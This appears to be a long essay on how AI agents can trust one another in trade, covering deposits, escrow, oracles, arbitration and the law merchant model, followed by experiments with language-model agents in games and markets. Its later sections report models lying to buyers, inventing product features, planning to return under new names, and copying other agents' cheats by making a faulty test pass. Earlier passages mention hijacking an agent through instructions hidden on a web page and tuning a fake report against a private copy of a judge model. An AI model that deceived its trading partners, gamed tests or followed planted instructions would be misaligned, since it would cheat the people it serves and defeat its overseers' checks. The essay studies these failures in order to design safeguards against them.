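There is little evidence of real use so far. In an earlier part of the *ERC-8183* discussion, developers announced a first deployment on a test network and an evaluator contract on Base. Docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0*, the documentation for a developer kit, lists a working contract on the main network of Monad, another blockchain. These deployments show the software is available, but they don't show that agents regularly use it to hire one another.

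During tests in April 2026 with jobs worth one test dollar each, the evaluator's software failed to read one provider's address and automatically rejected the job. The developers fixed the bug and ran the evaluation again, but the contract did not accept the new verdict because the rejection was already final. The corrected software gave the provider a poor score and would also have rejected the job. Nobody lost real money, but a provider with a deposit at stake could have lost it through a software error.

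The operator of a similar system outside the blockchain, running since December 2025, wrote in the same discussion that the evaluator was the hardest part to build and that low-effort work quickly filled the market without a filter based on reputation. Other participants objected that the standard isn't specific to AI agents, since people could use it in the same way. That seems right, so experience with human escrow should be a fair guide to the standard's weaknesses.

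### Deposits that honest agents can't afford

Deposits are hardest on newcomers, who need the largest ones because they have the least future business to lose, but who often have the least money. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing an economy of agents, calculates a deposit of $376,259 for each high-risk task in a moderate scenario. At 10% a year, locking up that sum costs about $103 a day. The proposal acknowledges that only agents with cheap access to capital could sensibly take such work. Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, also worries that deposit-based systems could concentrate power among the agents with the most resources.

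Gatta and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of deposits by investing them and passing on the return, though they could then lose value. *AgentCity* proposes that small agents pool their money and share the losses. That makes the deposit affordable but weakens the deterrent. If ten sellers each contribute a tenth of the $1,600, a cheat that is caught loses only $160 of its own. With a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss is $280, including lost future business, against a gain of $1,000. The other nine would need a way to screen members or make the cheat repay them.

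Another problem is that one deposit may back many promises at once. A $1,600 deposit can safely back one order after another, because each order ends before the next begins. But if the seller accepts ten $1,200 orders at the same time, it can gain $10,000 by cheating on all of them. At least one of the ten buyers will almost certainly notice, but the seller loses only $2,000, its deposit and future business together. The deposit would have to be about $9,600 to deter the seller from cheating.

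A smart contract can prevent this by reserving part of the deposit for each order. But it can only count orders registered with it, and the seller may have taken others privately or on another blockchain. A buyer therefore needs to know how much of the deposit is reserved for its own order, not just the total.

### When honest sellers lose their deposits

Honest sellers sometimes lose their deposits by mistake. Suppose this happens in a share *e* of honest deals, and that the seller loses its future business too. An honest seller then loses *e*(*D* + *V*) on average and a cheat loses *q*(*D* + *V*). Only the difference between them deters cheating, so the condition becomes

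*G* ≤ (*q* − *e*)(*D* + *V*).

If the buyer pays for the market report in advance and 5% of honest reports lead to a false finding, the smallest deposit that deters cheating rises from $1,600 to about $1,820. An honest seller then loses an average of $111 per order to mistakes, more than half its $200 profit. At an error rate of 10%, the deposit must be at least $2,100 and the average loss is $250, so honest sellers would refuse the work. With these numbers, no deposit can both deter cheats and attract honest sellers if the error rate is above about 8%.

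This agrees with a more general result that Raub describes. If honest parties never lose their hostages, there is no upper limit on how valuable a hostage can be. If they can lose them through events outside their control, there is a limit, which depends on how much they gain from the deal.

The number of false findings may also depend on who receives the forfeited money. If the buyer gets it, a dishonest buyer has a reason to make false complaints. The contract can remove that reason by destroying the money, much as Williamson's king sends as a hostage a daughter the captors don't want, but then the victims of real cheating get no compensation. Raub reports that compensation strongly increased trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments with people. One compromise is to repay the buyer's actual loss and destroy the rest. A dishonest buyer could still gain from a false complaint, but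 less than if the buyer received the whole deposit.

### Who feels the loss?

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat would also lose the deposit. For an AI agent, these may be different parties. The operator usually owns the money, while the agent chooses what to write in the report.

A deposit can deter an operator from ordering its agent to cheat. It can also make an honest operator more careful. Suppose the operator's agent spends the full $1,000 on research but still makes up some of the results in one report out of 20. Each of those reports has a 50% chance of being detected, which would cost the operator $2,000 in deposit and future business, so the operator loses an average of $50 per order. Supervision that prevented this would be worth up to $50 per order. A deposit can thus lead the operator to inspect its agent more closely, using instructions and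 logs that it might never show the buyer.

Whether a deposit deters cheating depends on whether the operator can control the agent. An agent that tries to finish as many reports as possible may ignore the operator's deposit unless its instructions or training make it take the possible loss into account. An attacker may also take over an honest agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that the agent reads. The attacker has no deposit at stake, so requiring a larger one from the operator wouldn't deter the attack.

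Having the agent forfeit something other than money doesn't necessarily help. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests compute bonds, in which an agent loses processor time or credits for running AI models. But these, like money, usually belong to the operator, so losing them would deter the agent itself only if it wanted the computing power for some purpose of its own.

Chaffer proposes that an agent that commits serious misconduct should lose all its staked tokens and be forced to undergo retraining. The threat of retraining might deter an agent that wants to keep its current goals, but neither retraining nor deletion would deter one that doesn't care whether it continues in its present form. The proposal is purely theoretical, and it keeps human reviewers for contested penalties.

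If an outside investor lends a newcomer its deposit, the investor bears the loss if the deposit is forfeited. The newcomer may then have little reason to behave well, but the investor has a strong reason to examine it before lending. Buyers would be relying on the investor's judgment, which deserves more trust if the investor has lost money on bad agents before.

A deposit can protect the buyer even if nobody on the seller's side minds losing it, as long as the buyer receives the money. If a made-up report is worthless, the buyer loses the $1,200 it paid. With a 50% chance of detecting the fraud, a $2,400 deposit would cover that loss on average, but only over many orders, because in any single case the buyer receives either $2,400 or nothing.

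## Who decides whether a deal was kept, and who enforces the decision?

A deposit deters cheating only if somebody can determine that the seller cheated and has the power to take the money. For the $1,200 market report, somebody has to judge whether the research behind it was real. A smart contract can hold the money and pay it out, but it can't make that judgment.

### What a smart contract can check

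If two agents want to swap one cryptocurrency for another on the same blockchain, a smart contract can make both transfers in a single step, so that either both happen or neither does. It needs no outside information, because the blockchain records who owns the coins. *The Agent Economy* (2026) extends the idea to hired work. A smart contract sets the terms and holds the hiring agent's payment. The other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays if it is valid.

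But a contract can't look up a shipping price on a website. Every computer that maintains the blockchain has to run the contract and get the same result, and a website might give them different answers at different moments (*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, 2026). The price therefore has to come from an oracle, and whoever controls the oracle can control the money. The need to trust an oracle in a system designed to work without trust is called the oracle problem. In 2022, attackers took more than $400 million from blockchain-based financial services by manipulating oracles in 41 attacks.

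Even a perfectly reliable source of prices could not settle whether a seller did careful research. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, point out that contract law relies on ideas such as good faith and reasonableness, which require interpretation. A program that must produce the same result on every computer can only apply fixed rules. They add that Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included arbitrators in his design.

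### Why two strangers need a third party

Two strangers can't guarantee a fair swap on their own, even if both items are digital and easy to recognise. A swap is fair if both sides get what they wanted or neither gets anything of value. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, describes a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi that no exchange of messages between the two can ensure fairness.

Suppose such a procedure existed for the table of shipping prices, and the buyer could read the table only after receiving the seller's tenth message. The seller doesn't trust the buyer, so it sends the tenth message only if it can already collect the payment. But then it could stop after the ninth message and still collect the payment, so the procedure isn't fair. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that a fair exchange requires a participant that everyone trusts in advance, even on a network that always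 delivers messages within a known time.

These results rule out a guarantee, but agents can still make cheating unprofitable or limit their losses from it. If the table has 50 rows, the buyer could pay a cent for each row as it arrives, and neither side would have much more than a cent at risk. A market report is harder to sell this way, because most of its value may lie in the conclusion.

The deposit contracts described earlier are consistent with the proof because the blockchain is a third party. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) explicitly uses a trusted blockchain as the arbiter.

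The third party doesn't have to handle every sale. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol in which the third party acts only if one side cheats or crashes. In a version that Pagnia and colleagues describe, the seller first sends the table in encrypted form, along with a copy of the key that only the third party can unlock. The buyer pays, and the seller sends the key. If the seller doesn't, the buyer can prove that it paid and get the key from the third party. The seller could supply a useless key, but it also has to sign what it sends, so the third party can tell who cheated.

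### Tests, repeat runs, evaluators and arbitrators

Some work is easy to judge. If an agent has to find the two prime factors of a large number, a smart contract can multiply the factors it submits and check that the product matches. A forecast is much harder to judge, because its faults appear late and may look like bad luck.

Suppose the market report predicts whether shipping prices will rise over the next year. Careful research gets this right 70% of the time, and a coin toss 50%. Holding the $1,200 payment in escrow for a year costs the seller $120 at 10% interest, more than half its $200 profit. If the seller also forfeits money whenever the forecast is wrong, an honest seller forfeits it 30% of the time, and a cheat who skips the research and tosses a coin 50%. Cheating raises the chance of forfeiture by only 20 percentage points, so the seller needs $1,000/0.2 = $5,000 at stake before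 the $1,000 of research is worth doing. An honest seller would then forfeit $1,500 on average, so it would refuse the order at this price.

Automatic tests cost almost nothing, but a seller can produce work that passes the test and is otherwise useless. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer that wants a text on some topic and tests it for a list of keywords. A seller that knows the list can string together any text containing those words. A buyer that writes the test can also cheat, by making the test secretly send it the text and then report a failure. The third party can prevent this by running the test in a sealed environment or by offering only standard tests.

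Repeating the work catches more but costs as much as the original, which is 25 cents for a table and $1,000 for a report. Checking orders at random is cheaper. If a repeat run always exposes a made-up report, checking one order in ten costs an average of $100 per order, but the seller must have $10,000 at stake. Checking half the orders raises the average cost to $500 and lowers the required stake to $2,000. Repeat runs are less conclusive for language models, since two honest runs can produce different reports and two copies of one model can make the same mistake. A checker that nearly always sees honest work may also save money by approving everything unread. The buyer can guard against that by occasionally sending it a report known to be false.

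A named evaluator, as in ERC-8183, can read the report and use its judgment, but its fee would exceed the price of a shipping table. A single evaluator may also be mistaken, biased or open to bribes.

An arbitrator can hear both sides and consider what they meant by a vague promise. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) suggests that agents keep signed, timestamped records on a blockchain, which a wronged agent could take to an arbitrator or a court. But a hearing takes people's time, so few would bring a case over a small purchase. A hearing also helps only if the arbitrator can identify someone who will pay or whom a court can force to pay. Fisher and McCormack want every agent's authority to be traceable to an identifiable person, with stricter checks for larger deals. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, which would gain business from such a system, but an award against an anonymous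 wallet is indeed hard to collect.

### A jury with money at stake

A contract can also send a dispute to a jury whose members can lose money if they judge badly. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses an oracle called UMA that works roughly this way. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. The outcome stands unless somebody challenges it, and a challenge can lead to a vote among the owners of UMA's tokens, with one vote per token. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* gives typical figures of about $750 for each side's bond, two hours for challenges and two days for a vote.

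Most questions never need the jury. Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%, in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. The low dispute rate makes the system cheap for large bets, but a $750 bond is too large for small purchases such as a $0.50 shipping table.

The disputed cases are less reassuring. In one, people bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. It sold 32 bitcoins before the deadline but did not disclose the sale until June 1 (The Defiant, 2026). Yet 98.6% of the voting power supported "No" (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). Whether or not the voters read the rules correctly, knowing about the sale was not enough to predict the payout.

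The rules can also change. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came after the question went to the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. Two agents that use a jury should therefore agree in advance on who may interpret their contract.

Some jurors also have money on the verdict. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 disputes and found that in 36 of them, voters had active bets on the question they were deciding. Their votes matched their bets every time. They may have voted honestly, since anyone who believes the answer is "No" has reason to bet and vote that way, but the losing side still has little reason to accept the verdict. A few voters can also hold much of the voting power. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reported that nine token holders controlled half the voting power in a $345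 million dispute over whether the United States and Iran had reached a "permanent" peace.

Fining jurors for wrong votes doesn't fully solve this. The contract has no independent way to check the truth, so it has to treat the majority's answer as correct. A juror who thinks the majority will be wrong therefore expects to be fined for voting honestly.

### A judge who only keeps records

A judge may not need the power to take anyone's money. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed this with a model inspired by the medieval trade fairs of Champagne. In their model, no two merchants ever meet twice and nobody can see how a partner behaved before, so without a judge they all cheat. The judge, called the law merchant, changes this through the following steps:

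1. Each merchant pays a fee to ask whether its partner has an unpaid fine.
2. If both have asked and neither has a fine outstanding, they trade honestly. Otherwise they don't deal.
3. A merchant that gets cheated can complain at its own expense, but only if it paid for the check in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and orders the cheat to compensate the victim.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse. If it refuses, the judge records the unpaid fine.

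Nobody forces the cheat to pay, but if it doesn't, later partners will refuse to deal with it. The rule about complaints gives merchants a selfish reason to check one another, and these checks also protect everyone else.

Suppose the check costs 0.1 and a complaint 0.5, in the same points as the payoffs for the shipping table. An honest deal is then worth 1.9, compared with 1 for no deal, so an unpaid fine costs the cheat 0.9 in every later round. The fine must be at least 1 to cancel the gain from cheating, and at least 0.5 or victims won't bother to complain. It must also be no more than

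0.9 × δ/(1 − δ),

or the cheat will prefer to walk away. When δ is 0.8, any fine from 1 to 3.6 works. The lowest δ for which some fine works is about 0.53, hardly more than the 0.5 that two agents need if they always deal with each other.

The system breaks down if checks, complaints or payments cost too much. If a check costs 0.5 and half of every fine is lost before it reaches the victim, δ must be at least 0.67 for the system to work. A check that costs a full point uses up the whole gain from trade.

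Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, emphasises that the judge has to provide little information. Each merchant only has to know whether its partner has an unpaid fine, so a blockchain that shows a trader's entire history is more than the system needs. A registry of AI agents could work with a single yes-or-no entry for each name.

But the entry is useful only if the judge decides correctly and agents can't escape their fines by changing names. Competing registries would also have to share their records. Milgrom and colleagues note that a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and still be welcome in Champagne, and an agent could similarly cheat on one trading platform and keep trading on another.

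Edwards and Ogilvie challenge the model's historical example in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, finding that public authorities, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. This does not affect the model's mathematics, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that a judge without enforcement power can sustain trade in practice.

### Contracts made by AI agents

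Public courts can already enforce many contracts made by AI agents, because the law treats an agent's actions as those of the person or company behind it. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that purchases by AI agents can be valid under it. The Massachusetts version, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable" to the person it binds (quoted by TinyFish).

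The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which was the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024. The model law expressly covers systems that don't behave deterministically, which would include language models, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it.

It is less clear what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. Zhai (2026) argues in *Autonomous systems* that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with unexpected outputs. The American Arbitration Association has warned, according to Forkast, that companies could be bound by deals their agents weren't authorised to make, for instance if they ratify a deal by accepting it afterwards. If courts take this view, a seller can rely on an agent's promise without knowing the agent's private instructions.

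An AI agent has no legal existence of its own, so the seller has to sue its operator. As with arbitration, this works only if the seller knows who the operator is and which court has authority over it.

### Shared law or shared values?

If courts could reliably enforce contracts, an agent would have less reason to care what its partner wants. Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to humans and AIs in general. He compares it to choosing a country to retire in, where you would care much more about whether theft is kept in check and your savings buy a good life than about how residents answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs have the right values and more about whether humans and AIs share a law that both accept. He expects such a law to protect humans even after AIs become far more capable, provided the AIs use the same law to keep peace among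 themselves.

Powerful AIs could ignore the law. One reply to this objection is that a group that wants to rob a weaker minority has to recruit most of the powerful first, and anyone it approaches may report it. Potential recruits also have to worry that they will be the next minority. These risks would deter AIs as well as humans. But the deterrent fails if one agent is stronger than all the others together. It is also weaker if society has an obvious dividing line, such as the one between AIs and humans, because an AI that expects all other AIs to side against humans has less to fear from joining in.

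Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, describes how a deal could fall through even if the courts work well today. He imagines two AI companies considering whether to share their future profits so that neither has to race the other. The first company worries that the second one's AI, built to enrich that company's shareholders, will create a hidden agent that earns money and pays the shareholders directly. The first company would struggle to claim its share because the money would never pass through the second. It also worries that the AI might corrupt the court. It therefore refuses the deal, even if the second company's managers fully intend to keep it.

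O'Keefe proposes that both companies promise to use only AIs that obey the law, and let a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, verify this. Legal enforcement would then depend on inspection, but the inspector would only have to establish that the AI will follow the law, not learn everything it values, and the companies wouldn't have to show each other their designs.

### Who can trust the judge?

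Whoever enforces a deal needs enough power over both sides. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) explicitly assumes that the third party in a fair exchange has enough leverage to make an unwilling participant comply. A court gets this power from the state. A smart contract has power only over the money already inside it, but a large enough deposit can let it enforce the deal without anyone having to find or overpower the cheat.

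The evaluator must also be hard to bribe. A seller that gains $1,000 by making up the market report could offer the evaluator almost that much to approve it. Suppose the evaluator earns $12 per case and would lose all its future business if the bribe were exposed. If exposure were certain, the threat would deter the evaluator only if it expected at least 84 more cases. If only one bribe in ten came to light, it would have to expect more than 800.

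A dishonest evaluator can also extort money from honest sellers. With $1,200 in escrow, a $400 deposit and $400 of future profit at stake, an honest seller might pay up to $2,000 to prevent a false rejection. A larger deposit deters the seller from cheating but increases what the evaluator can demand.

Milgrom and colleagues studied a similar threat, in which the law merchant demands a bribe from honest traders and otherwise reports a fine that doesn't exist. They found an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again. The law merchant then gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. With the costs used above, this equilibrium requires a δ of at least 0.68, compared with 0.53 when the law merchant is honest. They thought it was harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid fine from bribing the law merchant to hide it, since both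 gain, and they did not solve that problem.

Agents could appoint a second judge to watch the first, but they would then need a reason to trust the second. At some point they have to rely on a judge's incentives or find out how the judge will decide. Pagnia and colleagues write that knowing how a third party will behave takes "detailed code inspection" and secure hardware, and that most people leave this to experts. Someone then has to look inside the judge instead of the trading agents.

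Agents have much less to inspect if they all use one smart contract. If each of 1,000 agents had to examine all the others, they would need 999,000 inspections. With a shared contract, each agent has to read only one program, or they can all rely on the same audit. The contract's code is also public and far shorter than a neural network, and because agents inspect it instead of each other, they can keep their own designs private.

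Anyone who reads the code can see which decisions the contract leaves to people. For example, OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited part of UMA's system, describes controls that let administrators set bond sizes and restrict who may propose an answer. An audit can reveal these powers, but not how administrators will use them or how token holders will vote.

If the judge is a language model, it is another neural network that the agents can't read. They only have to study one network, though, and can compare its verdicts on thousands of old cases. But if its weights are public, a seller can run a private copy and revise a made-up report until the copy approves it. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, but requires the agents to trust whoever runs the judge.

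## How well do these arrangements work among AI agents in experiments?

The calculations so far assume that an agent works out which action benefits it most and then takes it. Language models may misjudge or ignore their incentives, so the arrangements could work less well in practice than calculated. In 2026, researchers tested several of these arrangements on models in games and simulated markets.

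### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to earn as many points as it could for itself, and gave the moves neutral labels so that the models would not just recall a famous game. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

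One of the four games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the shipping table. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price and the cheaper one takes business from the other, which tempts both to undercut. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three, including any who paid nothing.

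The models played each game both without any added arrangement and under several arrangements. With repeated dealings, the same agents played each other again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could see the last three rounds. With track records, partners changed every round, and each agent could see its new partner's recent moves. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how those agents' own partners had behaved.

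A mediator is a rule, known to the agents in advance, that decides for any agent that hands over its decision. For the shipping table, the rule could be to keep the deal if both agents hand over their decisions and, if only one does, to cheat the other on its behalf. Two agents that use this mediator get 2 each. If only one uses it, the other gets at most 1 because the mediator cheats it.

A contract changes the payoffs by making one agent pay another after certain moves. Suppose a side that cheats must pay the other 1.5. Cheating an honest partner then earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 each side earns when both are honest. Being honest with a cheat earns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 each side gets when both cheat and their payments cancel. Honesty is therefore the better move whatever the partner does. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the group voted, and the agents then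 decided whether to use the winning proposal.

In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column gives the average after better-scoring models have spread.

| | Six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated dealings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Track record, partner only | 0.32 | not tested |
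| Track record, including earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A score is roughly the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. Perfect, free inspection would raise each score to 1, so the most inspection could add is 0.20 for contracts, 0.41 for repeated dealings, and 0.68 or more for a track record.

For the second column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. The simulation began with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without any arrangement, switching pushed out GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With repeated dealings, mediators or contracts, switching favoured cooperation. But the simulation included only six existing general-purpose models, so a model built to exploit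 the others might still do well.

Some of the losses in the first column came from mistakes in reasoning rather than selfish play. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. The models were better at writing contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as cheating whatever the partner did, and a group needed only one good proposal. The trust game was harder. Claude's success rate was 83%, and the other models' rates ranged from 50% to 67%.

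### Why track records did worse

In theory, a track record can sustain full cooperation at δ = 0.8, just as repeated dealings can, but the models had trouble using it. When partners changed, all but the Gemini models cheated in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Agents then met partners with bad records and cheated them 80% to 100% of the time.

Agents gained little from a good record. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. This may partly reflect a general decline in trust, since agents lacked a history only in the first round. But if buyers treated sellers this way, a seller would have little reason to protect its reputation.

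More information did not help. The fuller record scored lower than the simple one, though the gap is small compared with the margins of error (0.10 and 0.14). Showing more past rounds also tended to reduce cooperation, as did a higher chance of future rounds, even though that should make a good reputation more valuable. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions with track records, and returning a favour never appeared.

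Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' reasoning for 15 possible justifications. The most common were the model's own payoff and strategic equilibrium. The legibility of the model's strategy almost never appeared. This is only weak evidence about whether agents would adopt legible designs, because these agents could not show one another their code. They could only behave predictably, and their partners might not notice.

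The design also leaves out the main practical problems with the substitutes. Agents can't change their names, and all records are true, whereas *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that removing suspected fake feedback left many real agents with no reputation. Contracts take effect without cost or error. A cost of 0.21 per deal would lower the score for contracts to the score for repeated dealings. For the seller of the shipping table, that is about 5 cents, the top of the estimated range of fees for an escrow job on the cheaper blockchains.

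### Markets in which sellers can lie

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to run every buyer and seller, and let sellers lie about their products. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product, $1 on a low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then leave a good or bad rating.

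In a second version of the market, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the claim was false. Lying earns $2 more than selling a high-quality product honestly, so the deposit deters a selfish seller if buyers challenge at least a quarter of false claims.

Sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales per run (13% of all sales) with ratings alone and 14.0 (3%) with deposits. They also earned 32% more with deposits, and the benefit to buyers nearly doubled, partly because buyers were willing to buy more. These are averages of only five runs, and the number of counterfeit sales varied a lot between runs.

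Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new name, though nobody had suggested either plan. Where deposits were available, product quality did not fall towards the end, which fits the theory.

But deposits worked less well when messages warned sellers of a price war. Sellers then made 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The platform set the prices throughout, so the messages seem to have affected the sellers' reasoning rather than their profits. Challenges were also always decided correctly in this market, which removes the hardest part of enforcing a real deposit.

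An agent also has to connect a penalty with its own conduct. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had competing models write product listings. Even when told to be honest, the models made up product features at rates of 63% to 80%. The platform couldn't check the claims, so it relied on customer complaints, some of which were mistaken.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that applies only when complaints exceed a threshold set slightly above the normal rate of mistaken ones. Above that threshold, the penalty for the same number of complaints is about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest rating, because customers check the claims of trusted sellers less carefully. The penalty protected customers by reducing liars' sales. Sellers became much more honest when a fall in their rating was followed by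 a short note asking them to reconsider what might have caused it. Stating the rule in their instructions did not lead them to correct themselves in the same way. An operator that wants its agent to respond to a deposit or a rating may therefore need to add a similar reminder.

Buyers can also misread incentives. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied markets for services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what work is needed. Four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. Theory predicts little effect here because everyone knew which round was the last. But the buyers also chose mainly by price and did not consider how much a seller could gain by cheating. This is a problem for Klein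 and Leffler's price premium, which works only if customers are willing to pay it.

Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem worked better. In single-round markets with this rule, all buyers took part, though sellers could still overcharge them. Fraud also almost disappeared when the sellers' instructions told them to care about fairness or everyone's total benefit. But a buyer would have to see those instructions to rely on them, which is the kind of inspection these arrangements are meant to replace.

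### New names and false gossip

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what happens when a cheat can switch to a new account. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One fraudster ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones, using a different writing style for each account. When an account's share of positive votes fell below 30%, the fraudster replaced the account with a new one that started at 80%.

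With three fraudulent accounts, the fraudster took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it had 75% of the accounts but took only 10% to 17% of revenue, depending on the model that ran the buyers, so buyers avoided many bad offers. But they also avoided good ones, and the number of bids fell from about ten a round to six. The fraudster's revenue therefore understates the damage to honest sellers.

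The ratings were informative even here. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while those of the fraudulent accounts fell to between 40% and 50% on average, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Telling them to compare the price, description and rating before buying reduced the fraudster's share by about 30% in the market with six fraudulent accounts. A lower starting score for new accounts would also have helped, though it would have put honest newcomers at the usual disadvantage.

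Track records worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In each round, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to help another, and no two agents met more than once. Without shared information, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When the other agent could post a public message about what had happened, the rate rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model.

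Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never helped but praised each other and made false complaints about honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience. But the attackers could not change their names. When agents knew which round was the last, most reasoning models refused to help even when agents could gossip, as the theory predicts.

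Several differences could explain why public messages worked so much better than the records in Tewolde and colleagues' study. Zhu and colleagues gave future rounds more weight (0.99 instead of 0.8) and reported each model's results separately instead of mixing six models. Their messages included a judgment, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, and not just a list of moves. Helping fell sharply when they replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 whose meaning the agents had not agreed on. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. A registry for language models may therefore need to include reasons for its verdicts, although a single yes-or-no entry is enough in the model of the law merchant.

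Other experiments also disagree about how models respond to changing partners. *SODE* (2026) found that models generally cooperate more with partners that have a better public score, and that reasoning models distinguish more clearly between good and bad scores. But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the small open models either cooperated at high rates whether or not their partners changed, or cooperated more when they did, while people in the same game cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner. So a seller can't assume that a result for one model will hold for the model that runs its next customer.

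### When agents copy a cheat

In all these markets, agents could learn from what happened to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of learning, with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions forbade them to tailor the code to a test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

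Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, and code that passed the visible tests was automatically labelled as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models also copied cheats. When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

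Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the code cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both signals permission and shows agents how to pass the test, and that rejecting it removes only the permission. Warnings helped more, especially before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

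Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating did not carry over to the next problem in these networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a different experiment, where agents went on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

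These agents broke a rule about tests rather than stealing from a trading partner, and they had no deposit or customers to lose, so the results don't show that fraud would spread through a market at the same rate. But a public log of deals resembles the shared record in these experiments, and other sellers could learn from it which tricks buyers fail to notice.

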